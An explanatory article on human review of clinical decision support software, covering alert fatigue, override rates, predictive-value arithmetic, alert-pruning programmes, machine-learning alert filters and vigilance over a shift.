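# Human review of automated clinical recommendations: alert fatigue, missed errors and slow correction

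## What does it mean for a clinician to review an automated recommendation?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. The advice may be a pop-up about a drug allergy, a number that estimates the risk of an infection, or a few paragraphs commenting on a treatment plan. This advice usually appears inside the electronic health record, the program in which staff read notes and enter orders. In most cases the software only recommends, and a physician, nurse or pharmacist decides what to do. Hospitals count on that person to catch the software's errors.

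The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer, and calls the clinician the "final filter". It warns that this arrangement assumes people review automated output effectively and consistently, and that they do not always do so.

### Rules, scores and language models

Most decision support still consists of rules that people wrote in advance, according to *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* (January 2025). Such a rule displays a message when the patient's record and the clinician's order meet set conditions. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (Boettcher, Shallal and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Henry Ford Health, a hospital group in Detroit, uses for sinus infections. The alert appears when a prescriber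 has entered a diagnosis of acute bacterial sinusitis and signs an order for an antibiotic other than the hospital's two preferred drugs, or for a course longer than five days. It offers ready-filled five-day prescriptions for the preferred drugs. The prescriber can take one of them, or select "alternative antibiotic is required" and continue.

The Henry Ford alert is interruptive, meaning that the prescriber must respond before continuing work. A passive alert, such as a coloured flag in the chart, does not interrupt work. A hard stop blocks the order unless the prescriber meets a set condition. The Henry Ford alert is not a hard stop, because the prescriber can keep the original prescription with one click.

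A predictive risk score replaces the written rule with a calculation. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, software combines vital signs, laboratory results and other data into an estimate of risk, and sends an alert when the estimate passes a threshold. In many newer scores, a program derived the formula from past records and may have picked up misleading patterns in them. AHRQ gives the hypothetical case of a model trained on hospital records in which most of the sepsis cases came from intensive care. Such a model might treat a bed in intensive care as a sign of sepsis and underestimate the risk to a sick patient on a general ward, and a physician who sees only the score would be unlikely to notice the error.

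The newest kind of automated recommendation is free-text advice from a large language model. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, first offered it at the click of a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* explains that the clinician's notes went to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returned possible diagnoses, further tests and treatment suggestions. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of a later version, which showed advice automatically while the clinician was writing up the visit, with red alerts for serious concerns. Clinicians could accept, modify or disregard the advice, so reviewing it meant deciding which parts to act on, rather than only accepting or rejecting the whole. In 1,000 encounters with red alerts, they followed the advice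 fully in 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

### The path of one prescription

One example is an antibiotic for a child in a hospital emergency department. The timings below come from several hospitals, each of which measured a different part of the process.

The physician picks the drug on a structured form that offers the usual doses. The software immediately checks the order against the rest of the record for allergies, duplicate drugs or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. Shermock, Shermock and Schepel (2023) describe this process in American and Finnish hospitals in *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*. If a rule matches, an alert appears, and the physician reviews it in seconds. At Henry Ford, the median time to acknowledge the sinusitis alert was 7 seconds, and half of all responses took between 4 and 15. McDaniel, Burlison and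 colleagues (2015), in *Alert dwell time*, measured a median of 8 seconds across 25,965 warnings about drug interactions. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* reports that when physicians in Singapore dismissed an alert, they did so in under three seconds 79.5% of the time.

A quick response can still be careful, because a physician who has just examined the child may know the answer before the alert opens. But nobody can look up an unfamiliar drug interaction in three seconds, so a response that fast can only draw on what the physician already had in mind.

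The physician accepts the recommendation or overrides it. Overriding an alert means proceeding without doing what it recommends, which can be right or wrong. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One interviewee described patients whose charts list an opioid allergy because the drug once made them itch. Every new opioid order sets off the warning, and the clinician has to state again that the allergy is not real.

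In American hospitals, a pharmacist normally verifies each order next, before anyone dispenses the drug, except when the need is urgent or the drug is given in a physician's presence. *Pharmacy Optimization of Antibiotic Verification and Preparation for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* reports that at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, the median time from ordering an intravenous antibiotic to verifying the order fell from 21 minutes to 7 after the pharmacy reorganised its queue. Delivery time to the emergency department fell from 43 minutes to 27, but the first dose still reached the child about 50 minutes after the order.

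The Pittsburgh figures also show how easily patients can receive a drug that no pharmacist has checked. Before the change, nurses could take vials straight from an automated cabinet on the ward, and 37% of antibiotic orders had no pharmacist verification before the dose. (Hospitals call this an override too, though the nurse bypasses the cabinet's lock rather than an alert.) Afterwards the share was 7%. The project showed that pharmacists reviewed more orders before the dose without delaying treatment, but the hospital did not record what they corrected, so the number of errors caught by the extra review is unknown.

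In Finland, pharmacists often check an order after the drug has been given. Shermock and colleagues found that pharmacists at Helsinki University Hospital mostly verified selected orders, in some units and on weekdays, and that nurses could give the drug first, although the hospital had begun to introduce advance checks. "Pharmacist verification" can therefore mean approval before a drug is given or review afterwards, depending on the hospital.

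Last, the nurse scans a barcode at the bedside to confirm the patient, drug, dose, time and route. The scan compares the drug in hand with the order, so if the order has the wrong dose and the pharmacist has let it through, the scan will still show a match.

The prescription is finished after about an hour, but the alert will fire again tomorrow, and hospital staff can take weeks or months to decide whether it should. At Brigham and Women's, staff run a new alert in silent mode, invisible to clinicians, for a few weeks and sometimes a month before release. An information systems team then meets monthly to look at alerts that clinicians almost never accept, and takes some of them back to the committees that approved them. Out of thousands of alerts, the hospital usually retires between zero and two a month. Changes can also take months; an interviewee described waiting that long for the alerts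 on contrast dye to be updated to match a new hospital policy. At the Mayo Clinic, whoever proposed a new alert reports on its value within three months of its launch, according to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025).

### Two ways to go wrong, and three measures of accuracy

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice with less checking than the case calls for. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a physician accepts a pre-filled penicillin prescription for a patient whose allergy nobody entered in the chart. An omission error is failing to act because the software gave no alert.

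The sinusitis alert shows how the omission can happen. The rule checks which antibiotic the physician prescribes and for how long, but not whether the patient needs one. Boettcher and colleagues acknowledge that most diagnoses of acute sinusitis are mistaken and call for no antibiotic. If a physician prescribes the preferred drug for five days to someone with a cold, no alert appears. A physician who takes the absence of an alert as approval has made an omission error, even though the software worked as designed.

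How much an alert deserves to interrupt depends on how often it is right, and there is more than one way to count that. Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis score on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have sepsis (the figures are invented). Sensitivity is the share of real cases that set off the alert. At 80%, the alert fires for 16 of the 20 and misses 4. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom no alert fires. At 90%, the other 980 patients produce 98 false alarms. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a real problem, here 16 out of 114, or 14%. In general, with prevalence as the share of patients who have the condition:

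PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The score's positive predictive value depends heavily on how common sepsis is. On a ward where 100 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same score has a positive predictive value of 47%. Where sepsis is rare, six in seven alerts are for patients who don't have it, even though the score has respectable sensitivity and specificity. A lower threshold would catch some of the four missed cases but cause more false alarms.

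Setting that threshold takes judgement, and the people who set it are not the people the alerts interrupt. The clinicians Khan and Schnipper interviewed would accept false alarms for serious conditions but wanted fewer for minor ones. Committee members said that safety leaders leaned towards over-alerting in general. Over-alerting leads to alert fatigue, in which people exposed to many alerts of little value respond less to all alerts, including important ones.

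### Approving, monitoring, auditing

"Human review" covers several activities. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervening, and distinguishes several layers of it. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient oversees the software in real time. A safety officer who tracks the software's accuracy over many scans, and has it retrained when the accuracy drifts, oversees the system as a whole. Another layer covers compliance with regulations and contracts.

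Real-time review takes two forms. In one, nothing happens until a person approves it, as with a prescription. In the other, a person monitors many outputs and steps in only on exceptions, as when a nurse watches the risk scores of a whole ward. The reviewer never makes an individual decision about most of these patients, so no one may look at a score that is low but should have been high.

Every form of review depends on the conditions that Gaube and colleagues list: the reviewer needs relevant information in time to use it, the skill to interpret it, the authority to act, and an available intervention. Any of these can be missing. A sepsis score without reasons gives the reviewer too little information. Time is short at Penda, where the median consultation lasted 11 minutes and clinicians had to examine the patient and write notes as well as read the advice. Skill is also a problem there,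 because Kenyan clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to ask. That is a good reason to give them the tool, but it also makes the tool's mistakes harder for them to spot. The intervention was unavailable for one of the most overridden alerts at the Mayo Clinic, which required blood transfusion paperwork that staff could not complete during the encounter in which the alert fired.

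A reviewer with authority can refuse a recommendation as well as accept it. Gaube and colleagues describe an illusion of human control when an organisation holds reviewers responsible for harm but gives them no real means of preventing it. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance can have much the same effect, even if no one forbids reviewers to refuse.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The suspicion that automation leaves people with a job they do badly predates this software. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made the case for industrial plants, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers regard human operators as unreliable, so they automate everything they can. Operators are left with the tasks designers could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the machine.

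Bainbridge called the plant operator's task of monitoring a computer impossible. People cannot attend for long to a display on which almost nothing happens, so designers add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers may require a written log to keep operators alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check its reasoning as it runs, so the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

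She also saw that skill fades without practice, so an operator who must take over in a crisis may be less able to do it. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran a plant by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it.

The argument applies only partly to medicine. A physician answering a drug alert has examined the patient and chosen the drug, so they are doing more than monitoring a system. The argument applies better to a nurse following a ward's risk scores, or to a physician covering other physicians' patients at night. How well it applies also depends on the software. Bainbridge recommended that a computer under human supervision make decisions by methods, and at a pace, that the supervisor can follow, even if this makes it somewhat less efficient. A rule that displays its reason comes close to meeting this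 standard, unlike a risk score that nobody can explain.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits her paper, argues that safety specialists tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. A clinician provides that variation by overriding a warning about an allergy the patient never had.

### One patient or many

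A clinician at the bedside sees one patient and can know things about that patient that never reached the record. In institutional review, committees, safety teams, vendors and regulators check how a system performs across many patients, but they lack this bedside knowledge. One alert at the Mayo Clinic warned staff when a patient lacked the isolation precautions that an infection called for. Overrides of this alert climbed steeply in April 2023, mostly at a single location. Each nurse saw just another irrelevant alert, and only people who plotted months of alerts together could see the rise.

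The plot did not show the reason for the rise. A panel of more than thirty specialists did not recognise the alert, and technical staff found no error in its logic. Only by talking to people on the wards did the team learn that the rise had come around the time the clinic ended universal masking for COVID-19, a policy change that nobody would have found by reading the alert's code.

Institutions also need to make someone responsible for reviewing alerts. *Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19* reports that staff at NYU Langone Health in New York reviewed alerts only ad hoc before the pandemic, and later moved to a system that sends each alert's owner its firing rate and tracks whether a review took place. The choice of measure also matters. Khan and Schnipper found that administrators judged an alert successful if it fired as designed, while clinicians asked whether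 it changed a patient's care. The override rate, the usual summary figure, can't settle that disagreement, because a rate of 95% may mean that the alert is worthless or that staff are ignoring a good one. To find out which, a committee has to read individual patients' charts.

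## How does alert volume change what clinicians notice?

Hospital software generates many alerts that staff never see. Al Wahsh and colleagues counted 51.1 million alert events in hospital care at the Mayo Clinic between January and June 2023. In 92.7% of them, the software showed a passive alert or logged the event without showing anything. The other 3.7 million interrupted someone and came from about 1,500 distinct alerts.

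Eleven of those 1,500 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these eleven about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest. Al Wahsh and colleagues excluded warnings about drug interactions and drug allergies, so their figures understate how often the software interrupted prescribing physicians.

The alert with the most overrides reminds physicians that nobody has verified the list of medicines a patient was taking before admission. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff took no action 99% of the time. Pharmacists and physicians share the job of verifying the list, and the alert appears if a physician opens the list before the pharmacist has finished, when the physician is still waiting for the pharmacist's part. Nurses overrode an alert about suicidal thoughts 98% of the time. A diagnosis such as depression anywhere on the patient's problem list could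 trigger it, regardless of why the patient was in hospital, and it gave the nurse no action to take. About half of the interruptions came from alerts with a regulatory or compliance purpose, which a hospital can't simply switch off.

The isolation alert fired far more often when the clinic ended universal masking, and it came to account for almost 10% of overrides. Infection specialists had wanted a list of patients with the wrong precautions for infection control administrators to work through. The clinic later changed the alert so that it also interrupted bedside staff. Nurses at the affected site, many of them new to the job, thought policing isolation rules was not their role. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended no longer showing the alert to nurses and running it silently for the administrators.

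In all these cases, staff had an understandable reason to dismiss the alert. The counts can't show whether dismissing so many alerts made the same staff more likely to miss one that mattered.

### Workload, repetition or bad alerts

High override rates, which researchers often attribute to alert fatigue, could have several causes, each calling for a different remedy. If clinicians are overloaded and have more to take in than they have time to sort, a hospital should cut the number of alerts or the amount of work. If they have become desensitised, responding less to an alert the more often they see it, it would help to retire old alerts or change how they look. If the alerts are poor and clinicians are right to dismiss them, the hospital needs to fix the rules that trigger them.

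Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested the first two explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, for instance that a vaccine or a diabetes test was due, and about 1,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

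Alert acceptance had no clear relation to the number of patients a clinician saw or the number of visits, which suggests that sheer workload was not the cause. If desensitisation were the cause, acceptance of a new reminder should have peaked early and then declined. Ancker and colleagues could follow six new reminders for long enough to check this, and only one showed the pattern. That reminder was to give older patients a flu vaccine, and acceptance probably declined because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on.

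Clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when they received more of them per visit and when a larger share were repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of acceptance, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats with a further 10% reduction. Repeats made up about a quarter of all reminders and a third of drug warnings.

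Ancker and colleagues count repeated alerts as a form of overload because clinicians have to deal with them but learn little from them. But clinicians often have good reason to dismiss a repeat. For example, a patient who refused a vaccine in October will probably refuse it in November. When clinicians had overridden the first reminder about a patient, they overrode 87.9% of the later ones, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted the first. Clinicians may have stopped reading the reminders, but these figures are at least as consistent with their having already made a decision about the patient.

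The study also compared clinicians whose patients differed, and it did not assign alerts at random. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which is hard to reconcile with a simple overload theory. Ancker and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had patients on many medicines, which could affect both the number of warnings and the acceptance of reminders. The drug warnings were little use for testing either theory because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate had almost no room to fall.

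Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues cite a study by Embi and Leonard (2012) in which the response rate to alerts prompting physicians to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Such alerts do little for the patient being seen, so physicians may have lost interest in them faster than they would in safety warnings.

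Evidence on alert volume is mixed. A review of drug alerts by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. But Miller and colleagues (2011) had experts read the charts of patients whose clinicians had overridden interaction warnings for warfarin, a blood thinner, and the only factor they could link to inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. This finding is more relevant than most of the research because it concerns overrides that were wrong. In a randomised trial outside the health record, Baseman and colleagues (2013) sent public health messages by email, fax or text. With each additional message per week, the odds that recipients remembered the content of a message fell by 41%.

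The timing of alerts matters as well as their number. One participant interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described opening a chart for a specific purpose and getting a prompt to update the patient's resuscitation status, which was not a priority at that moment. Staff reported quickly dismissing such alerts. Some felt little fatigue from the least useful alerts because they had stopped relying on them. This low fatigue is not a good sign, because people who expect alerts to be useless are also unlikely to read an important one.

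### Checking whether the overrides were right

Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, examined whether physicians were right to dismiss alerts at University Hospitals Leuven, a Belgian teaching hospital with almost 2,000 beds. They studied only drug interactions that the hospital's experts had classed as very severe. Physicians had to type a reason and confirm it with a password to override one of these warnings, yet they overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings over two years.

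Clinical pharmacists then reviewed 14,320 of the overrides. They took no action in 96.8% of cases, because they considered the interaction irrelevant or the override justified. They sent the physician a recommendation in the other 453 cases (3.2%).

Most of the bad warnings came from two design decisions. The software searched for interacting drugs within seven days on either side of a new prescription, whether or not the patient would take them together. A physician who switched a patient from one blood thinner to another therefore got a warning even after stopping the first drug. Combinations of blood thinners produced half of the very severe warnings. Nearly a third concerned pairs of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm by lengthening the QT interval on an electrocardiogram. The software didn't use the patient's own QT measurement, so it warned about patients with normal electrocardiograms.

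The Leuven figures are good evidence that most overrides were reasonable. However, the pharmacists read each physician's stated reason before judging the override, which may have inclined them to agree, and the study did not follow up whether patients came to harm. The exceptions were also serious. In 88 of the reviewed overrides, the patient really was on two blood thinners at once, and physicians accepted the pharmacist's advice every time. Across all interactions, they accepted 79.2% of the recommendations, so in about 360 cases a physician dismissed the software's warning and then took similar advice from a pharmacist.

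Physicians thought better of the system than their override rate suggests. In a survey, 88.4% of respondents rated it moderately to very useful, and almost half said that a warning had led them to change a prescription in the previous three months. Only about one physician in ten replied, and those who did may have viewed the system more favourably than the rest. Respondents also disagreed about which warnings to keep. The blood thinner warning was rated least useful by 56 of them and most useful by 53.

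In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) found that physicians at two hospitals in Riyadh overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million medication alerts over two and a half years. Almost 80% of the alerts were for duplicate drugs. For example, a physician prescribing nine milligrams of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software could treat each tablet as a duplicate of the last. Inpatient orders triggered more than three alerts per medicine.

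Two pharmacists assessed 307 of the overrides and considered 79.5% of them appropriate. The share was much lower for two types of allergy alert, at 23 of 37 and 16 of 37. These two types made up only 0.3% of all alerts, so physicians in Riyadh had to find each one among more than 300 alerts on average.

*Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026), however, reports that hospital physicians repeatedly override more than 90% of allergy alerts and that most of these overrides were appropriate. In that literature, prescribers judged their own decisions, whereas in Riyadh the pharmacists judged someone else's.

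The reasons physicians in Riyadh gave for overriding alerts are little help in telling good overrides from bad. They chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides, and the most common actual reason was "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why the physician overrode the alert. They rarely wrote in the text box, and 68% of the entries there were nonsense such as "CCCC".

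*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) assessed alerts and physicians' responses separately. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the charts behind 382 medication alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. Only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) were relevant to the patient. The reviewers considered the physician's response appropriate in 92.4% of all cases, mostly because the physician had rightly ignored an irrelevant alert.

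Physicians, however, failed to follow 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. The alerts led to 13 good responses and 8 bad ones, in which physicians followed bad advice. The sample came from 20 drugs whose alerts physicians frequently overrode, so it probably makes the system look worse than it was. The reviewers also agreed only moderately about the alerts and less about the responses. Even so, the results show that physicians can be right more than nine times in ten and still fail to follow about half of the relevant alerts.

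### Why the override rate does not measure fatigue

Suppose physicians enter 1,000 orders, of which 10 (1%) are hazardous, and the software has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It flags 9 of the 10 hazardous orders and 99 of the 990 safe ones. Of these 108 alerts, 9 are true, so the positive predictive value is about 8%.

Now suppose programmers raise the specificity to 98% without changing the sensitivity. The software still catches 9 hazardous orders, but false alarms fall from 99 to about 20, and the positive predictive value rises to 31%. Raising the sensitivity to 100% instead would catch the tenth hazardous order but leave the positive predictive value at 9%. When hazards are rare, specificity largely determines how many alerts a physician has to read.

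The table adds the override rates of two imaginary physicians. One dismisses every false alarm and acts on every true alert. The other dismisses every false alarm and three of the nine true alerts.

| | Specificity 90% | Specificity 98% |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms | 99 | about 20 |
| All alerts | 108 | about 29 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 31% |
| Override rate of a physician who makes no mistakes | 92% | 69% |
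| Override rate of a physician who misses three hazards | 94% | 79% |

With the poorer software, missing a third of the hazards raises the override rate by less than three percentage points, which a hospital tracking only this rate could easily overlook. Better software lowers the perfect physician's override rate from 92% to 69%, even though the physician is just as attentive. A high override rate therefore mostly reflects how many false alarms the software produces.

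In the Leuven data, physicians overrode 92.4% of warnings about one class of blood thinner combined with another blood thinner, and the same share of warnings about drugs that lose their effect because a second drug speeds up their breakdown. Pharmacists disagreed with 1.1% of the overrides they reviewed in the first group and 17.8% in the second, though the second figure rests on only 107 reviews. In Riyadh, physicians overrode one type of allergy alert only 49.3% of the time, far less than most other alerts, yet pharmacists judged more than half of those overrides to be wrong.

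Even positive predictive value can overstate an alert's usefulness, because clinicians may already know about the problem it correctly flags. One clinician whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed in Boston often disagreed with the hospital's sepsis flag and could not recall ever catching a new case because of it. A flag that appears after the team has started treatment counts as a true alert even though it is useless. Measurements of accuracy are also scarce. *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2018), a systematic review, found only 17 eligible studies that reported the predictive value, or the sensitivity and specificity, of alerts on orders.

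Hospitals also count overrides differently. In the Seoul emergency department, alerts appear as a line of text beside the order. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, calculated from the software's logs that physicians overrode 63.8% of them. When Park and colleagues later read the charts, they found that many physicians had withdrawn an order after an alert and then entered it again within 48 hours. Physicians had overridden at least 155 of the 182 alerts in the sample that the logs counted as accepted, which brought the sample's override rate to 92.9%. The choice of drugs and a change of alert database may explain part of the difference, but logs that record only a clinician's first response to an alert can badly overstate how often clinicians take advice.

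Yoo and colleagues also found some sign that physicians were not dismissing alerts indiscriminately. Physicians overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. Residents overrode slightly more than senior physicians did. Because these rates come from the same kind of log, the differences between groups are more informative than the rates themselves.

Research on alert fatigue has mostly neglected how to measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one reported a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue is a more likely explanation for overrides if clinicians override all types of alert at similar rates, regardless of importance.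 If they wrongly dismiss one type in particular, that alert may convey its seriousness poorly, in which case reducing the total number of alerts would do little good.

They propose to measure fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other causes. In the example above, this would mean tracking how many of the nine true alerts physicians act on, and counting the 99 false ones only when physicians wrongly follow them. This is a much better measure, but nobody has yet validated it. It also takes a lot of work, because someone has to judge the right response in each case, and the Seoul reviewers found it hard to agree on those judgments. It would also miss fatigue that set in before the baseline, which is a serious limitation in hospitals where staff have received thousands of alerts for years.

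### What hospitals gain by removing alerts

Removing an alert that is never right does not reduce safety, but most alerts are occasionally right, so removing them or narrowing their rules usually means losing a few true warnings. Suppose the change that raised specificity to 98% also reduced sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The software would then catch 8 of the 10 hazardous orders instead of 9. If physicians had been acting on 6 of the 9 true alerts, they would need to act on 6 of the remaining 8 to prevent as many errors, which would raise their response rate from 67% to 75%. Whether this kind of pruning is safe therefore depends on whether physicians pay more attention to the alerts that are left.

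Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) in Tennessee ran one of the best-known programmes for reducing alerts, called Clickbusters. Volunteers from the clinical staff reviewed alerts in a ten-step process that included checking the data and clinical evidence, discussing possible changes with the people affected, and testing those changes. They removed some alerts, changed when or to whom others appeared, and left the rest unchanged. Programme sponsors or clinical committees decided on the volunteers' recommendations. According to VUMC (2022), the organisers also awarded points and prizes based on each volunteer's overall effect on the system.

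McCoy, Russo and colleagues report in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* that two rounds of their programme covered 84 alerts and cut the number of alerts by more than 70,000 a week, or 15.4%, which implies that more than 380,000 a week remained. The programme saved clicks and involved clinicians in maintaining the software, but these results don't show whether staff responded any better to the remaining alerts.

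It matters who chooses which alerts to remove. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital where physicians ranked the alerts they found most troublesome. They put first a notice that pharmacists would not check a prescription entered after a certain hour. The safety and information departments removed two other types, one of which only stated that a drug was powerful. Physicians understandably dislike the late-prescription notice, but it warns them that the next check is missing.

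Removing alerts that clinicians always override can lower the override rate without changing how clinicians respond to the rest, so the improvements that some studies report may be artefacts. Ancker and colleagues cite work by Simpao and colleagues at a children's hospital, where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts. Suppose pharmacists had been accepting 7 of every 100 alerts. If the hospital deleted 50 that they always overrode, they would still accept 7, now out of 50, and the override rate would be 86%.

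A French-style division of labour between software and pharmacist offers slightly better evidence.

*Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* describes a hospital where alerts go to clinical pharmacists, who pass on to physicians only those they consider worth raising. After the hospital added drug doses to the alert rules, the share of alerts that pharmacists considered relevant rose from 28.5% to 32.0%, and physicians' acceptance of the pharmacists' advice rose from 61.5% to 72.2%. The removal of irrelevant alerts less easily explains the rise in acceptance here, because pharmacists were already filtering those alerts out. But the study is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and the physicians were responding to a colleague's recommendation rather than to an alert.

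Ray and colleagues conclude that no study has yet shown that an intervention prevented alert fatigue. The findings on warfarin warnings and repeated reminders still make it plausible that fewer alerts lead to better responses. A hospital could test this directly by randomly assigning clinicians to a pruned or an unpruned set of alerts and comparing how often each group acts on the same true warnings. Removing useless alerts is worthwhile even without such a trial, because it saves time.

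### Machine-learning filters

Reviewing alerts by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (2024) describes a method from Vanderbilt that analyses how users responded to past alerts and suggests changes to the rules, such as excluding a group of patients for whom staff nearly always dismiss the alert. Experts check each suggestion, and the result is still a written rule that people can read. The suggestions they approved would have removed 9.3% of alerts. The researchers think the method could achieve more elsewhere, because Vanderbilt's staff had already found some of the same improvements by hand.

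Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses MedAware, a commercial product that flags prescriptions likely to be mistakes. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's old rules, that the alerts were five times more clinically relevant, and that they caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. The account is second-hand and favourable to the product, and the last figure is ambiguous. If it means eight times as many changes per alert, the total number of changes fell by about 92%, because there were 100 times fewer alerts. That could still be a good result if the lost changes were trivial, but it would be very different from an eightfold increase in corrected prescriptions.

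The same source describes a study at two medical centres in Boston, in which the existing software would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. Reviewers considered 79.7% of a sample of MedAware's alerts clinically valid. Because a product like this raises new alerts as well as filtering old ones, a hospital that adopts it alongside its existing rules could end up with more interruptions.

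*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that filters trained on clinicians' responses may perpetuate poor clinical decisions. In Riyadh, pharmacists judged 21 of 37 overrides of one type of allergy alert wrong. A program trained on those physicians' behaviour would treat the overrides as evidence that the alerts were unnecessary and learn to hide them.

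The method in that paper uses the patient's history instead. If a patient with a recorded drug allergy has since taken the drug without trouble, the software can treat the alert as a false positive. This evidence doesn't depend on whether a hurried physician read the last warning. A prototype called HELIOT similarly combines written descriptions of past reactions with data on what the patient has tolerated. According to *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, HELIOT was more accurate than conventional rules, but its developers tested it only on synthetic patients.

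Evidence from practice is limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a narrative review, describes using machine learning to suppress alerts as feasible in single-site studies. Software that hides warnings should have to meet a higher standard than feasibility. Clinicians can override a bad alert, but if the software suppresses a good one, they have no chance to question it, and the hospital will learn of the mistake only if someone looks for it.

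*Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home* (2026) applied filters to the signals from patients wearing monitors after they left hospital. Requiring an abnormal reading to pass a clinically relevant threshold and last for a certain time cut the median from 74 alerts per patient per day to 5. The researchers did not establish whether the filtered system would still have raised an alert for the patients who were getting worse, so the drop in alerts is an incomplete measure of how well the filters worked.

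## Does attention run down over a shift?

Even if every alert were useful, clinicians might check advice less well the longer they have been at work. Discussions of this often merge three claims: that vigilance falls the longer a person watches for something rare, that judgement worsens after many decisions, and that sleep loss and long hours impair performance. AHRQ, for instance, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI model rarely makes errors, and calls this a vigilance decrement. That term normally means a decline with time on the task, but a clinician may trust a reliable model too much from the start of the shift.

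The three claims predict different things. If vigilance is the problem, a nurse who watches a ward's risk scores without a break will miss more in the second half-hour than in the first, and a pause will help. If decisions wear people down, a physician late in a clinic will choose whatever takes the least effort. The physician would override more alerts when one click dismisses them, but also accept more pre-filled prescriptions, and so could look sceptical of one tool and trusting of another. If sleep is the problem, a physician who was up all night will do badly with the first alert of the morning, before making any decisions, and a coffee break will not make up for the lost sleep.

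### Watching for something that seldom happens

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps, like a clock hand, and report the occasional double jump. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of this research by Klein and Feltmate (2025), notes that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

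An observer can miss more signals for different reasons. One is lower sensitivity, meaning that the observer is less able to tell a signal from a non-signal. Another is a stricter criterion, meaning that the observer wants stronger evidence before reporting anything. Researchers separate the two by counting false alarms as well as hits. Sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

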